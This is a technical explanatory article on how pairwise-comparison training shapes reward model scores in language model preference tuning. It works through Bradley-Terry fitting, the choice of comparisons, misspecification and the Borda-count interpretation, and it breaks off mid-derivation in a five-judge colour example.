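# Does a learned reward score depend on what the output was compared with?

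## How pairwise comparisons become a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these scores in training to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model learns to score from comparisons, in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The training data records only which of the two was better, but the reward model scores each response on its own. This raises the question of whether a response would have received a different score if the judges had compared it with something else.

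Developers collect comparisons because people find them easier to give than grades. Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate.

In 2026 comparisons are one training signal among several. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in September 2026, describes preference tuning as a stage used alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code. Preferences cover what no program can check. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's accompanying course gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish. Another signal comes from AI judges, which are language models that read a response, write a critique and derive a verdict from it. *Enhancing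 Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on some reasoning tasks such judges usually beat score-only reward models built on the same base model, though they cost more to run.

An AI judge can also supply the comparisons used to train a pairwise reward model, and a checkable problem can provide a ready-made pair, one correct solution and one incorrect. According to Lambert's textbook, most preference tuning still uses the pairwise model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the language model directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it uses the same formula.

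### From verdicts to scores

In *Lecture 2* of the course, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence" with two responses. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter blue light more than longer wavelengths. Response B attributes the colour to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". We can add a response C, which explains the mechanism correctly but takes a whole paragraph.

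Someone has to choose which pairs the judges compare. Three responses, A, B and C, make three possible pairs, and a dataset may contain all of them equally often, or A against B a thousand times and the others hardly at all. The judges pick a winner in each pair but do not always agree, so a pair has a win probability rather than a fixed winner. In an example from a table in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), A beats B in 9 out of 10 judgements, C beats B in 2 out of 3, and A beats C in 9 out of 11.

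Getting from these probabilities to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the score gap, the difference between the two scores, into a probability. A gap of zero gives an even chance, a large positive gap gives near-certainty, and a large negative gap gives near-certain defeat. Read backwards, the gap is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the example, scores of 0 for B, 0.69 for C and 2.20 for A reproduce all three win probabilities exactly:

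| Pair | Win probability of the first | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 9/10 | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| C against B | 2/3 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| A against C | 9/11 | 9 to 2 | 1.50 |

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley–Terry model in 1929, giving each competitor a "playing strength", and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought it into deep reinforcement learning (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017), where people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They likened the learned rewards to Elo ratings in chess, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

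A list of fitted scores for A, B and C would be of little use, because the trainers need scores for text that no judge has read. So they take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust its parameters $\theta$ to minimise a loss over the recorded verdicts. With $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

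For each verdict, the logistic function $\sigma$ converts the winner's score minus the loser's into the probability that the reward model gave to the actual result. The loss for that verdict is the negative logarithm of the probability, and the training loss is the average over all verdicts. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Occasional upsets keep the gaps between scores finite. If A beats B nine times in ten, widening the gap lowers the loss on A's nine wins but raises it on the one defeat, and the average is lowest where $\sigma$ of the gap equals 0.9, at a gap of 2.20.

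OpenAI applied this method to a general-purpose assistant in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which makes 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

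After training, scoring a response no longer involves the judges or the pairs they compared. The reward model takes the prompt and a new response D as input and outputs a number.

### Only the gaps count

Scores enter the loss only as differences between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose somebody adds a constant $c(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$. The gap becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

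and every predicted preference stays as it was. Scores of 100, 100.69 and 102.20 for B, C and A fit the judgements exactly as well as 0, 0.69 and 2.20. This constant is the prompt offset. It can differ from prompt to prompt, because the judges never compare an answer about the sky with an answer about tax law, and so the verdicts contain nothing that would line up the two scales.

Developers choose the zero point by convention. OpenAI's researchers shifted the InstructGPT reward model so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. A single shift like this sets the overall level but doesn't change any differences in offset between prompts. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to zero mean and constant spread, explaining that the learning problem does not fully determine the rewards' position. Statisticians often require the scores of all the items to sum to zero.

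The sum-to-zero convention can make a score appear to depend on the alternatives. Under it, A scores 1.23 in the three-way example. Adding a much stronger response, with a score of 4 on the old scale, lowers A's score to 0.47. Only the zero point has moved, so the gap between A and B is still 2.20 and every prediction about them is unchanged. Any test of whether scores depend on the alternatives therefore has to look at the gaps between scores.

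### What a response is compared with

The *menu* is the set of alternatives a response is compared with, and how often each one appears. The menu for response A might be B and C in equal shares, or B nine times out of ten and C the rest of the time. *Menu dependence* is a change in the score gap between two responses caused only by a change in the menu, while the prompt and the two responses stay the same.

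The *response pool* is the distribution from which the menu of responses to a prompt is drawn. It may consist of samples from the model in training, but Zhao lists other sources for the rejected response in a pair: an earlier version of the model, a generator built to produce bad answers, or human writers. The choice of source affects what the reward model can learn. If every rejected response is plainly bad, it may learn about coarse features such as format but little about subtle factual errors.

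A pool does not yet settle who meets whom. The *comparison distribution* records how often each pair of responses is compared, whichever of the two wins. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define it from the records themselves. If $P(x,y,y')$ is the share of records in which $y$ beats $y'$ on prompt $x$, then

$$\tilde{P}(x,\{y,y'\}) \propto P(x,y,y') + P(x,y',y).$$

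The probability that A beats B is the number of records in which A wins divided by the total number of records comparing the two. If A wins 900 records and B wins 100, the win probability is 900 out of 1,000, or 0.9. The total of 1,000 reflects the comparison distribution, which is how often each pair is compared. Halving the budget for this pair changes the total but should not change the win probability.

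Developers sometimes deliberately skew which outputs get compared. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, drew many candidate pairs of clips, and sent judges the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Two clips from the same pool could therefore have very different chances of reaching a judge.

When a trained reward model scores D, its input contains no alternatives to D. Any menu dependence in its score must therefore come from the model's parameters, which were set during training.

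Pukdee and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the Bradley-Terry loss is an average, over pairs, of the mismatch between the true win probability and the one that the scores predict. They measure mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The comparison distribution sets the weights in this average, so a pair that appears ten times as often counts ten times as much in the fit.

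### Three questions about dependence

People who call a reward score "relative" may mean any of three things, and knowing whether one is true does not settle whether the others are.

A judge's preference between two options may depend on which other options are shown. For example, a judge might prefer A to B nine times in ten when reading only those two, but less often when C is also shown. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* rules this out by requiring that the relative standing of two options stay the same when a third is added or removed. R. Duncan Luce gave this condition a probabilistic form in his choice axiom of 1959, under which the odds of choosing one option over another are the same in every set that contains both. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 9, 1 and 2. A judge who follows the axiom and chooses from all three picks A with probability 9/12 and B with probability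 1/12, so the odds of A over B are 9 to 1, the same as when only A and B are shown.

*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) points out that Luce's rule and the Bradley-Terry model coincide for choices between two options. A dataset of isolated pairs cannot test whether real judges obey Luce's rule, since it contains no choices from larger sets. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because Lambert lists dependence on context and framing among the ways in which human preferences depart from the textbook axioms. The InstructGPT labellers ranked up to nine responses together, so they compared each pair with as many as seven other responses in the same task.

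Pairwise training alone doesn't make a single score meaningful by itself, because of the prompt offset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the gap between two scores predicts a preference, but a single score has no probabilistic interpretation without a separate calibration step. This applies even to a reward model with no menu dependence. In the sky example, the gap between A and B is 2.20 however often each pair appears, but A's own score is still arbitrary.

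The fitted gap between two outputs can depend on which pairs were sampled, even when the judges are perfectly steady. Suppose A beats B nine times in ten and C beats B two times in three, as before, but A beats C only six times in ten. The first two results imply a gap of 1.50 between A and C, while the third implies 0.41. No set of scores can match all three results, so the fitted scores are a compromise weighted towards the pairs that appear most often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling comparisons from many evaluators yields a score that reflects the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss, rather than a neutral "human preference".

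Such conflicts are probably common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that real data often violate the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model, which include that preferences are transitive, that one number captures everything annotators care about, and that it doesn't matter who the annotator is.

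## When the choice of comparisons makes no difference

With enough data, the choice of comparisons does not affect the score gaps that a reward model is trained towards if four conditions hold. First, each pair of responses has a fixed win probability, whatever else the judges compare. Second, one set of scores reproduces all of these probabilities. Third, the reward model is flexible enough to express those scores. Fourth, the comparisons are connected, which means that a chain of compared pairs links every response to every other.

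Each compared pair determines the gap between its two scores, which is the logarithm of the odds that one response is preferred to the other. These gaps add up along a chain. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 2 more than C, then A scores 3 more than C, even if no judge has compared A with C. Nine responses therefore need only eight compared pairs, as long as those pairs link all nine.

These eight pairs can make up a small part of the data. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, restate a theorem for comparisons that record a numerical margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game. The fitted scores approach the true ones if the number of comparisons keeps growing for every pair in one spanning tree, a set of pairs that connects all the items without forming a loop. This holds even if the least-compared pair in the tree makes up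 a share of the data that shrinks toward zero.

With win-or-lose verdicts and a finite dataset, the scores also stay finite only if there are some upsets. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, cite a 1957 condition that, however one splits the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other at least once.

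### The odds test

Whether one set of scores can reproduce all the win probabilities is a matter of arithmetic. Write $o_{AB}$ for the odds of A beating B. Scores exist only if, for any three responses,

$$o_{AB} \times o_{BC} \times o_{CA} = 1.$$

The odds around the triangle must multiply to one because their logarithms are score gaps, and the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A sum to zero. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth trace the rule to I. J. Good, who used it in 1955 to derive the Bradley-Terry model. Conversely, if every pair has a win probability strictly between 0 and 1 and every triple passes the test, there are scores that fit all the pairs. One can find them by giving any one response a score of zero and every other response the logarithm of its odds against that one. The triangle rule then ensures that the score gap between any other two responses matches the logarithm of their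 odds.

Suppose the odds are 2 for A over B, 3 for B over C and 6 for A over C. The odds of C over A are 1/6, and 2 × 3 × 1/6 = 1. The three gaps are 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79, so scores of 0 for C, 1.10 for B and 1.79 for A fit everything. Any two of the pairs are enough to recover them:

- A–B and B–C give A a lead over C of 0.69 + 1.10 = 1.79.
- A–B and A–C give B a lead over C of 1.79 − 0.69 = 1.10.
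- B–C and A–C give A a lead over B of 1.79 − 1.10 = 0.69.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) describes the same property in terms of a "bridge" between two items. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the inferred probability that one item beats the other is the same whichever third item links them.

Now let the odds of A over C fall from 6 to 2. The product becomes 2 × 3 × 1/2 = 3, and no scores fit all three pairs. What training finds depends on which pairs the judges compared:

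| Pairs compared | A's lead over B | B's lead over C | A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.79 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| B–C and A–C | −0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| All three, equally often | 0.36 | 0.72 | 1.07 |

In the third row, B scores higher than A, although judges who see the two together prefer A by two to one. The preferences contain no cycle, since a majority favours A over B, B over C and A over C. For the choice of comparisons to make no difference, the strengths of the preferences therefore have to match, in addition to the ranking being consistent.

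This requirement is hard to meet, and it quickly gets harder as the number of responses grows. Fang and colleagues note that $n$ responses have $n(n-1)/2$ win probabilities, while the Bradley-Terry model has only $n-1$ free parameters. For nine responses, eight score differences have to account for 36 probabilities.

A dataset can also have too few comparisons to reveal a failure. Each of the first three rows of the table fits its own two pairs perfectly, because two pairs form no loop and so cannot contradict each other. Singh and Davidov, whose statistical tests add up the discrepancies between observed results and fitted gaps, prove that the total is exactly zero, whatever the true preferences are, if the compared pairs form a tree, which has no loops. Where loops exist, the tests have found violations, for example among National Basketball Association teams.

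### Why the weights drop out

The loss decomposition by Pukdee and colleagues explains why a consistent set of odds makes the comparison distribution irrelevant. Take one pair, in which judges prefer $y$ with probability $\omega$ and the reward model predicts $p$. The average loss on this pair is

$$-\omega \log p - (1-\omega)\log(1-p) = H(\omega) + D(\omega \,\|\, p).$$

The term $H(\omega)$ is the entropy of the verdicts, which no choice of scores can reduce. $D(\omega\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the extra loss from a wrong prediction. If A beats B two times in three, the entropy is 0.637, and a model that predicts an even chance has an extra loss of 0.057.

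Summing over the dataset gives

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})\sim\tilde P}\big[D(\omega\,\|\,p_r)\big],$$

where $p_r$ is the probability predicted from the scores $r$, and neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the scores. The comparison distribution $\tilde P$ only supplies the weights. When some set of scores makes every error zero, the weighted total is zero under any weights, and no other scores that predict different probabilities for the compared pairs can match it. Comparing A with B a thousand times as often then changes nothing about where training ends up.

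*Misspecification* means that no assignment of scores reproduces the true preference probabilities. The weights then matter, because the fitted scores are a compromise between conflicting pairs. Disagreement between judges is a common cause of such conflicts. At the best fit, the weighted errors on the pairs that include any given response sum to zero. In a triangle, the weight of a pair times the size of its error is therefore the same for all three pairs. In the last row of the table, the weights are equal and each predicted probability is off by 0.078. If the judges compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the error on A–B would be a tenth of the error on each of the others.

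### A perfect fit can still depend on the menu

Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that always satisfies the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response from one distribution, $p_+(y\mid x)$, and independently draws the rejected response from another, $p_-(y\mid x)$. A strong and a weak language model could supply the two, with no judge reading either response. The odds for a pair are then the number of records with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected, divided by the number with the roles reversed. For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, this comes to

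$$o_{yy'} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}, \qquad \text{where } h(y) = \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

This is a ratio of one quantity for $y$ to the same quantity for $y'$, so it passes the odds test automatically. Up to the prompt offset, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}.$$

A response scores highly if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. The denominator is part of the menu. Suppose the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and consider two possible sources of rejected responses:

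| Probability of A, B, C among rejected responses | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.00 | −1.61 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

With the first source, the odds are 3 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 15 for A over C. With the second, they are 4/7, 3/2 and 6/7. Both sets of odds pass the test, and a reward model can fit either dataset without error. But A falls from first place to last, only because the weak model now writes A often. A perfect fit shows that one set of scores explains the dataset, but not that another menu would have produced the same scores. This example violates the condition that each pair has a fixed win probability, because the sampling determines which response counts as the winner. Best-of-N selection raises the same problem.

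The learned score does not depend on the choice of comparisons when judges have steady preferences, because their odds of preferring A to B are the same however often each appears. A developer who already knows the desired scores $r^*$ can also remove the dependence by drawing chosen responses from a distribution $p_+$ proportional to $e^{r^*}p_-$, where $p_-$ is the distribution of rejected responses. Any change in $p_-$ then produces a matching change in $p_+$, so the log ratio stays the same. Pukdee and colleagues do this in their experiments to vary the comparisons without changing the desired scores.

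Their theorem also gives a way to look for misspecification. If someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat a strong violation of independence as a warning sign. It isn't proof, because the Bradley-Terry model can hold without independence. In the consistent example with odds of 2, 3 and 6, the winner and loser are dependent because judges never compare a response with itself, but the scores still fit exactly. It is also hard in practice to test whether long texts are independent.

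### The same target, learned more or less precisely

Even when the choice of comparisons doesn't affect the target of training, it affects how closely a finite dataset approaches that target. When preferences are lopsided, a small error in one of them can greatly change a reward gap inferred through a third response. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.99 and B beats C with probability 0.02. If the model's estimate of the first probability is 1% too low, at 0.9801, the inferred probability of A beating C is 0.50. If it is 1% too high, at 0.9999, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96). Comparing A with C directly would have given a far more accurate estimate.

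Reward-model data is usually very sparse. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons. They contrast this with a chatbot leaderboard that had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models. A typical reward dataset therefore consists of isolated pairs, with no comparisons linking one pair to another. The neural network links them by scoring responses on features they share. What it learns from one pair, such as that a clear explanation beats a vague one, carries over to others.

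Pukdee and colleagues therefore define connectivity in a way that takes the network into account:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q[f-g]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are two scoring functions the model could express, $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ are the gaps they assign to a pair, and $Q$ is the distribution of responses the developer will test the model on. The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree on the training pairs. The denominator is the variance of their difference across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The infimum gives the worst case over all such $f$ and $g$. A value near zero means that two scoring functions can almost agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test responses.

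For three responses A, B and C, each with a free score and tested equally often, $\lambda$ is 3 if judges compare all three pairs equally often and 1.5 if they divide their comparisons evenly between A–B and B–C. It drops to about 0.045 if 99% of comparisons are A–B and 1% are B–C, and to zero without B–C. The first three designs have the same target when the odds are consistent, but the lopsided one needs far more data to reach it. In the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues, the bound on the squared error of the score gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

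Their synthetic experiments use 16 items and a small neural network as the true scoring function. They drew the rejected responses from distributions that ranged from heavily favouring low-scoring items to heavily favouring high-scoring ones, and adjusted the chosen responses so that the true scores never changed. Estimated connectivity was close to 4 when the rejected responses were drawn almost uniformly, and fell to 0.03 and 0.006 at the two extremes. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the size of the gaps between true scores, because a small error can reverse two responses with nearly equal scores. Improving the connectivity did not help when the margins were too small.

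A separate experiment looked at misspecification. Pukdee and colleagues took preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model and added cycles to them, raising the chance of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They chose the changes so that the best-fitting scores stayed the same, and trained on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons:

| Preferences | Error in scores, smallest to largest dataset | Error in win probabilities, smallest to largest dataset |
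|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.242 → 0.098 | 0.069 → 0.028 |
| With added cycles | 0.253 → 0.073 | 0.102 → 0.066 |

The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, but a large error in the win probabilities remained when cycles were added. This supports the claim that training finds the weighted best fit. It doesn't test whether that fit depends on what each output is compared with, because the comparison distribution was the same in both cases. The added cycles cancel out under those weights, but would shift the best-fitting scores under most others.

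Pukdee and colleagues then measured margin and connectivity on four public preference datasets. They trained one reward model per dataset, using 10,000 pairs to fit a linear scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on the same set of general instruction-following comparisons from UltraFeedback, relabeled by a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
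|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety. Their margins are larger than SHP's, but their connectivity to the test set and their accuracy are both much lower. UltraFeedback has the largest margin and the highest accuracy, though its connectivity is lower than SHP's.

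The pattern fits the theory, but four datasets are weak evidence for it. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but is slightly more accurate. The datasets differ in prompts and judges as well as in pairs, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of data. The connectivity figures are more useful for ranking the datasets than as absolute quantities. By definition, the value is 1 when training and test pairs follow the same distribution, but the measured value for UltraFeedback against itself is below 0.001.

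### Consistent judges and a model with too little capacity

If the reward model can't express the scores that the judges' preferences imply, its errors cannot all be zero, even when the judges are perfectly consistent. The weights then affect the learned scores again.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct an example with three responses whose true scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The judges follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the data is unlimited. The model, however, has a single adjustable parameter $t$, and close to its starting point it can only produce scores of the form $t$ for A, $-t$ for B and 0 for C. The result depends on which pair dominates the data:

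- If it is A–C, the true gap of 1 requires $t = 1$. The scores are 1, −1 and 0, which puts B, the best response, last.
- If it is A–B, the true gap of −1 requires $t = -0.5$. The scores are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, with B on top.

The odds pass the triangle test in both cases because the judges are the same and only the pair counts differ. When most comparisons are between A and C, training also makes the model less likely to write B, and the average true score of its output falls below its starting value.

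The example uses direct preference optimisation, where a response's implicit score depends on how far training has raised or lowered its probability. A separate reward model minimises the same loss, so the same argument applies whenever that model cannot represent the true scores, and the general error bound by Pukdee and colleagues includes a term for this case. It is less clear how much this matters for large networks, because the example's single parameter for three responses is an extreme restriction. Gopalan and colleagues improve on direct preference optimisation in tests with real language models, but they do not vary the pair counts in those tests, so the results don't measure how far a real model's scores would move.

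## Disagreement turns the score into a win rate against the pool

When disagreement among judges means that no set of scores fits every pair, training produces a compromise. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the same pool, the compromise scores rank responses by how often each beats a random draw from that pool.

### Matching the win rates

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the share of the response pool that consists of response $y$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers $y$ to $z$. The *pool win rate* of $y$ is the probability that it beats a random draw from the pool:

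$$W(y) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,P(y \succ z).$$

Drawing $y$ itself from the pool counts as half a win. In the blue-sky example, A beats B with probability 0.90 and C with probability 0.82. If the pool contains A, B and C in equal shares, A's pool win rate is (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.82)/3, or 0.74.

Now assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give every response any score. Raising the score of $y$ slightly lowers the loss on the comparisons that $y$ wins and raises it on those that $y$ loses. Against a single opponent $z$, the net change is the predicted win probability minus the true one. Adding up the opponents in proportion to their shares gives

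$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = 2\,\pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big],$$

with a factor of 2 because $y$ can be either member of the pair. At the best fit this derivative is zero for every response in the pool, so

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = W(y).$$

The left side is the win rate against the pool that the scores predict for $y$, and the right side is the true win rate. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves this equality for any pool. The predictions may be wrong for every pairing, but for each response the errors cancel over the pool.

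The ranking rule takes one more step, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out in a short proof. Let $f(t)$ be the predicted pool win rate of a response with score $t$:

$$f(t) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(t-r(z)\big).$$

Every term rises with $t$, so $f$ does too. Since $f(r(y)) = W(y)$ for every response, a higher pool win rate always goes with a higher score. The proof requires all responses to face the same mix of opponents, because otherwise each would have its own $f$. Drawing both members of a pair independently from one pool guarantees the same mix.

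The pool win rate depends on the pool even when judges are perfectly consistent. If A makes up 80% of the pool in the sky example, and B and C 10% each, A's pool win rate falls from 0.74 to 0.57 and B's from 0.31 to 0.16. But the curve $f$ also shifts, which cancels the change in win rates and keeps the fitted gap between A and B at 2.20. The two changes fail to cancel only when the model is misspecified.

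A real network cannot adjust each score separately, because every parameter affects many scores at once. The condition at the best fit then becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[W(y) - \hat W(y)\big]\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y) = 0,$$

averaged over prompts, where $\hat W(y)$ is the predicted pool win rate. The errors have to cancel across responses that share features, but need not vanish for each one. If the network cannot tell two responses apart, for example, it matches only their average win rate. The ranking rule is therefore exact for an idealised reward model and approximate for a trained one.

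### A voting rule inside the loss

Ranking by pool win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting method that Jean-Charles de Borda reintroduced in the 18th century. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its average win rate against its rivals.

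Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition back to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry and others after them rediscovered it, but all of these early versions assumed that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The result matters more without that assumption, because the scores then no longer describe the judges' preferences exactly and need another interpretation.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the theorem to language model training. They proved that the learned scores rank responses by Borda count when the compared pairs are a uniform random sample of all pairs. Their version adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single finite solution even if some response never loses.

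They also give an equivalent description for judges with fixed opinions. Each judge ranks the whole pool, which gives every response a percentile, and a response's pool win rate is its average percentile across the judges. How much a judge likes a response affects its win rate only by changing how many other responses in the pool rank below it.

A small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows the effect. The options are numbers from 0 to 1, and judges value those below 0.8 at face value. An option of 0.8 or more is worth either double its face value or nothing, with equal chances, depending on a variable that the reward model never receives. The option 1.0 is worth 1.0 on average, twice as much as the option 0.5. But it wins only 55% of its comparisons with the pool, while the option 0.5 wins 60%, and the learned scores closely followed the win rates. Judges who compare these two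 options directly split evenly, so which one scores higher depends on the rest of the pool.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues extended the theorem to arbitrary pools and to direct preference optimisation. With enough data, that method's implicit scores also rank responses by pool win rate. Shirali and colleagues stress that the scores depend on the pool even with infinite data and complete coverage of the responses, so collecting more comparisons from the same pool does not remove the dependence.

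Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several judgments on each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Training on these labels instead ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. If the majority preferences contain no cycles, this order is the same for every pool, since the top response beats all the others, the next beats all but the top one, and so on. But a 51% majority and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

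### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judge's verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. The obvious example is the judge's identity, but hidden context also includes the date, momentary mistakes, and the criterion the judge was asked to apply. The training data averages over all of these.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The hidden context is family income. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so responses that mention the grant receive low scores, although some students depend on the information.

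Averaging over judges can produce preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model, even when each judge follows it exactly. The model turns scores into probabilities through a curve, and the average of two points on a curve generally lies off the curve. Shirali and colleagues prove this with two equally common judges, one who scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another who scores them 1, 2 and 4. In the mixture, the odds are 4.15 for the third response over the second and 2.72 for the second over the first. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds for the third over the first would be the product of these, 11.29, but they are actually 11.00.

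That failure is tiny, and no choice of pool could change the gap between the first and third responses by more than about 0.03. Judges who disagree more sharply can depart much further from the model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with three judges, each with a fixed, consistent ranking. As a group, they prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each time by two to one.

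Hidden context does not make the ranking depend on the pool if it acts like random noise that is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under uniform sampling, the learned order then matches the order of average utility. The argument carries over to other pools because a response with higher average utility has better odds against every opponent than one with lower average utility, and so has a higher pool win rate.

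The gaps can still change in this case. Suppose A is one unit better than B, B is one unit better than C, and the noise in each comparison follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one. Then A beats B with probability 0.841, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.977. Adding the gaps implied by the first two comparisons puts A 3.34 above C, while the direct comparison puts A 3.76 above C. A ranks first and C last in every pool, but the fitted gap between them lies between these two values, depending on the pool.

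The same reasoning gives a general test for whether the pool can reverse an order. The difference between two pool win rates is

$$W(y) - W(y') = \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[P(y \succ z) - P(y' \succ z)\big].$$

If $y$ does at least as well as $y'$ against every opponent, including in their direct comparison, $y'$ cannot score higher than $y$ in any pool. If $y$ does better against some opponents and worse against others, which one scores higher depends on how common those opponents are in the pool.

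### Five judges and three colours

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which the order does depend on the pool. Five judges rank the colours red (R), green (G) and blue (B):

- Two judges rank them R, G, B.
- Three judges rank them B, R, G.

A majority of three to two prefers B to R. The same majority prefers B to G, and all five judges prefer R to G. Let $p_R$, $p_B$ and $g$ be the shares of R, B and G in the pool. The pool win rates of R and B are

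$$W(R) = 0.5\,p_R + 0.4\,p_B + g, \qquad W(B) = 0.6\,p_R + 0.5\,p_B + 0.6\,g.$$

Subtracting one from the other, and using $p_R + p_B = 1 - g$, gives

$$W(R) - W(B) = -0.1\,(1-g) + 0.4\,g = 0.5\,g - 0.1.$$

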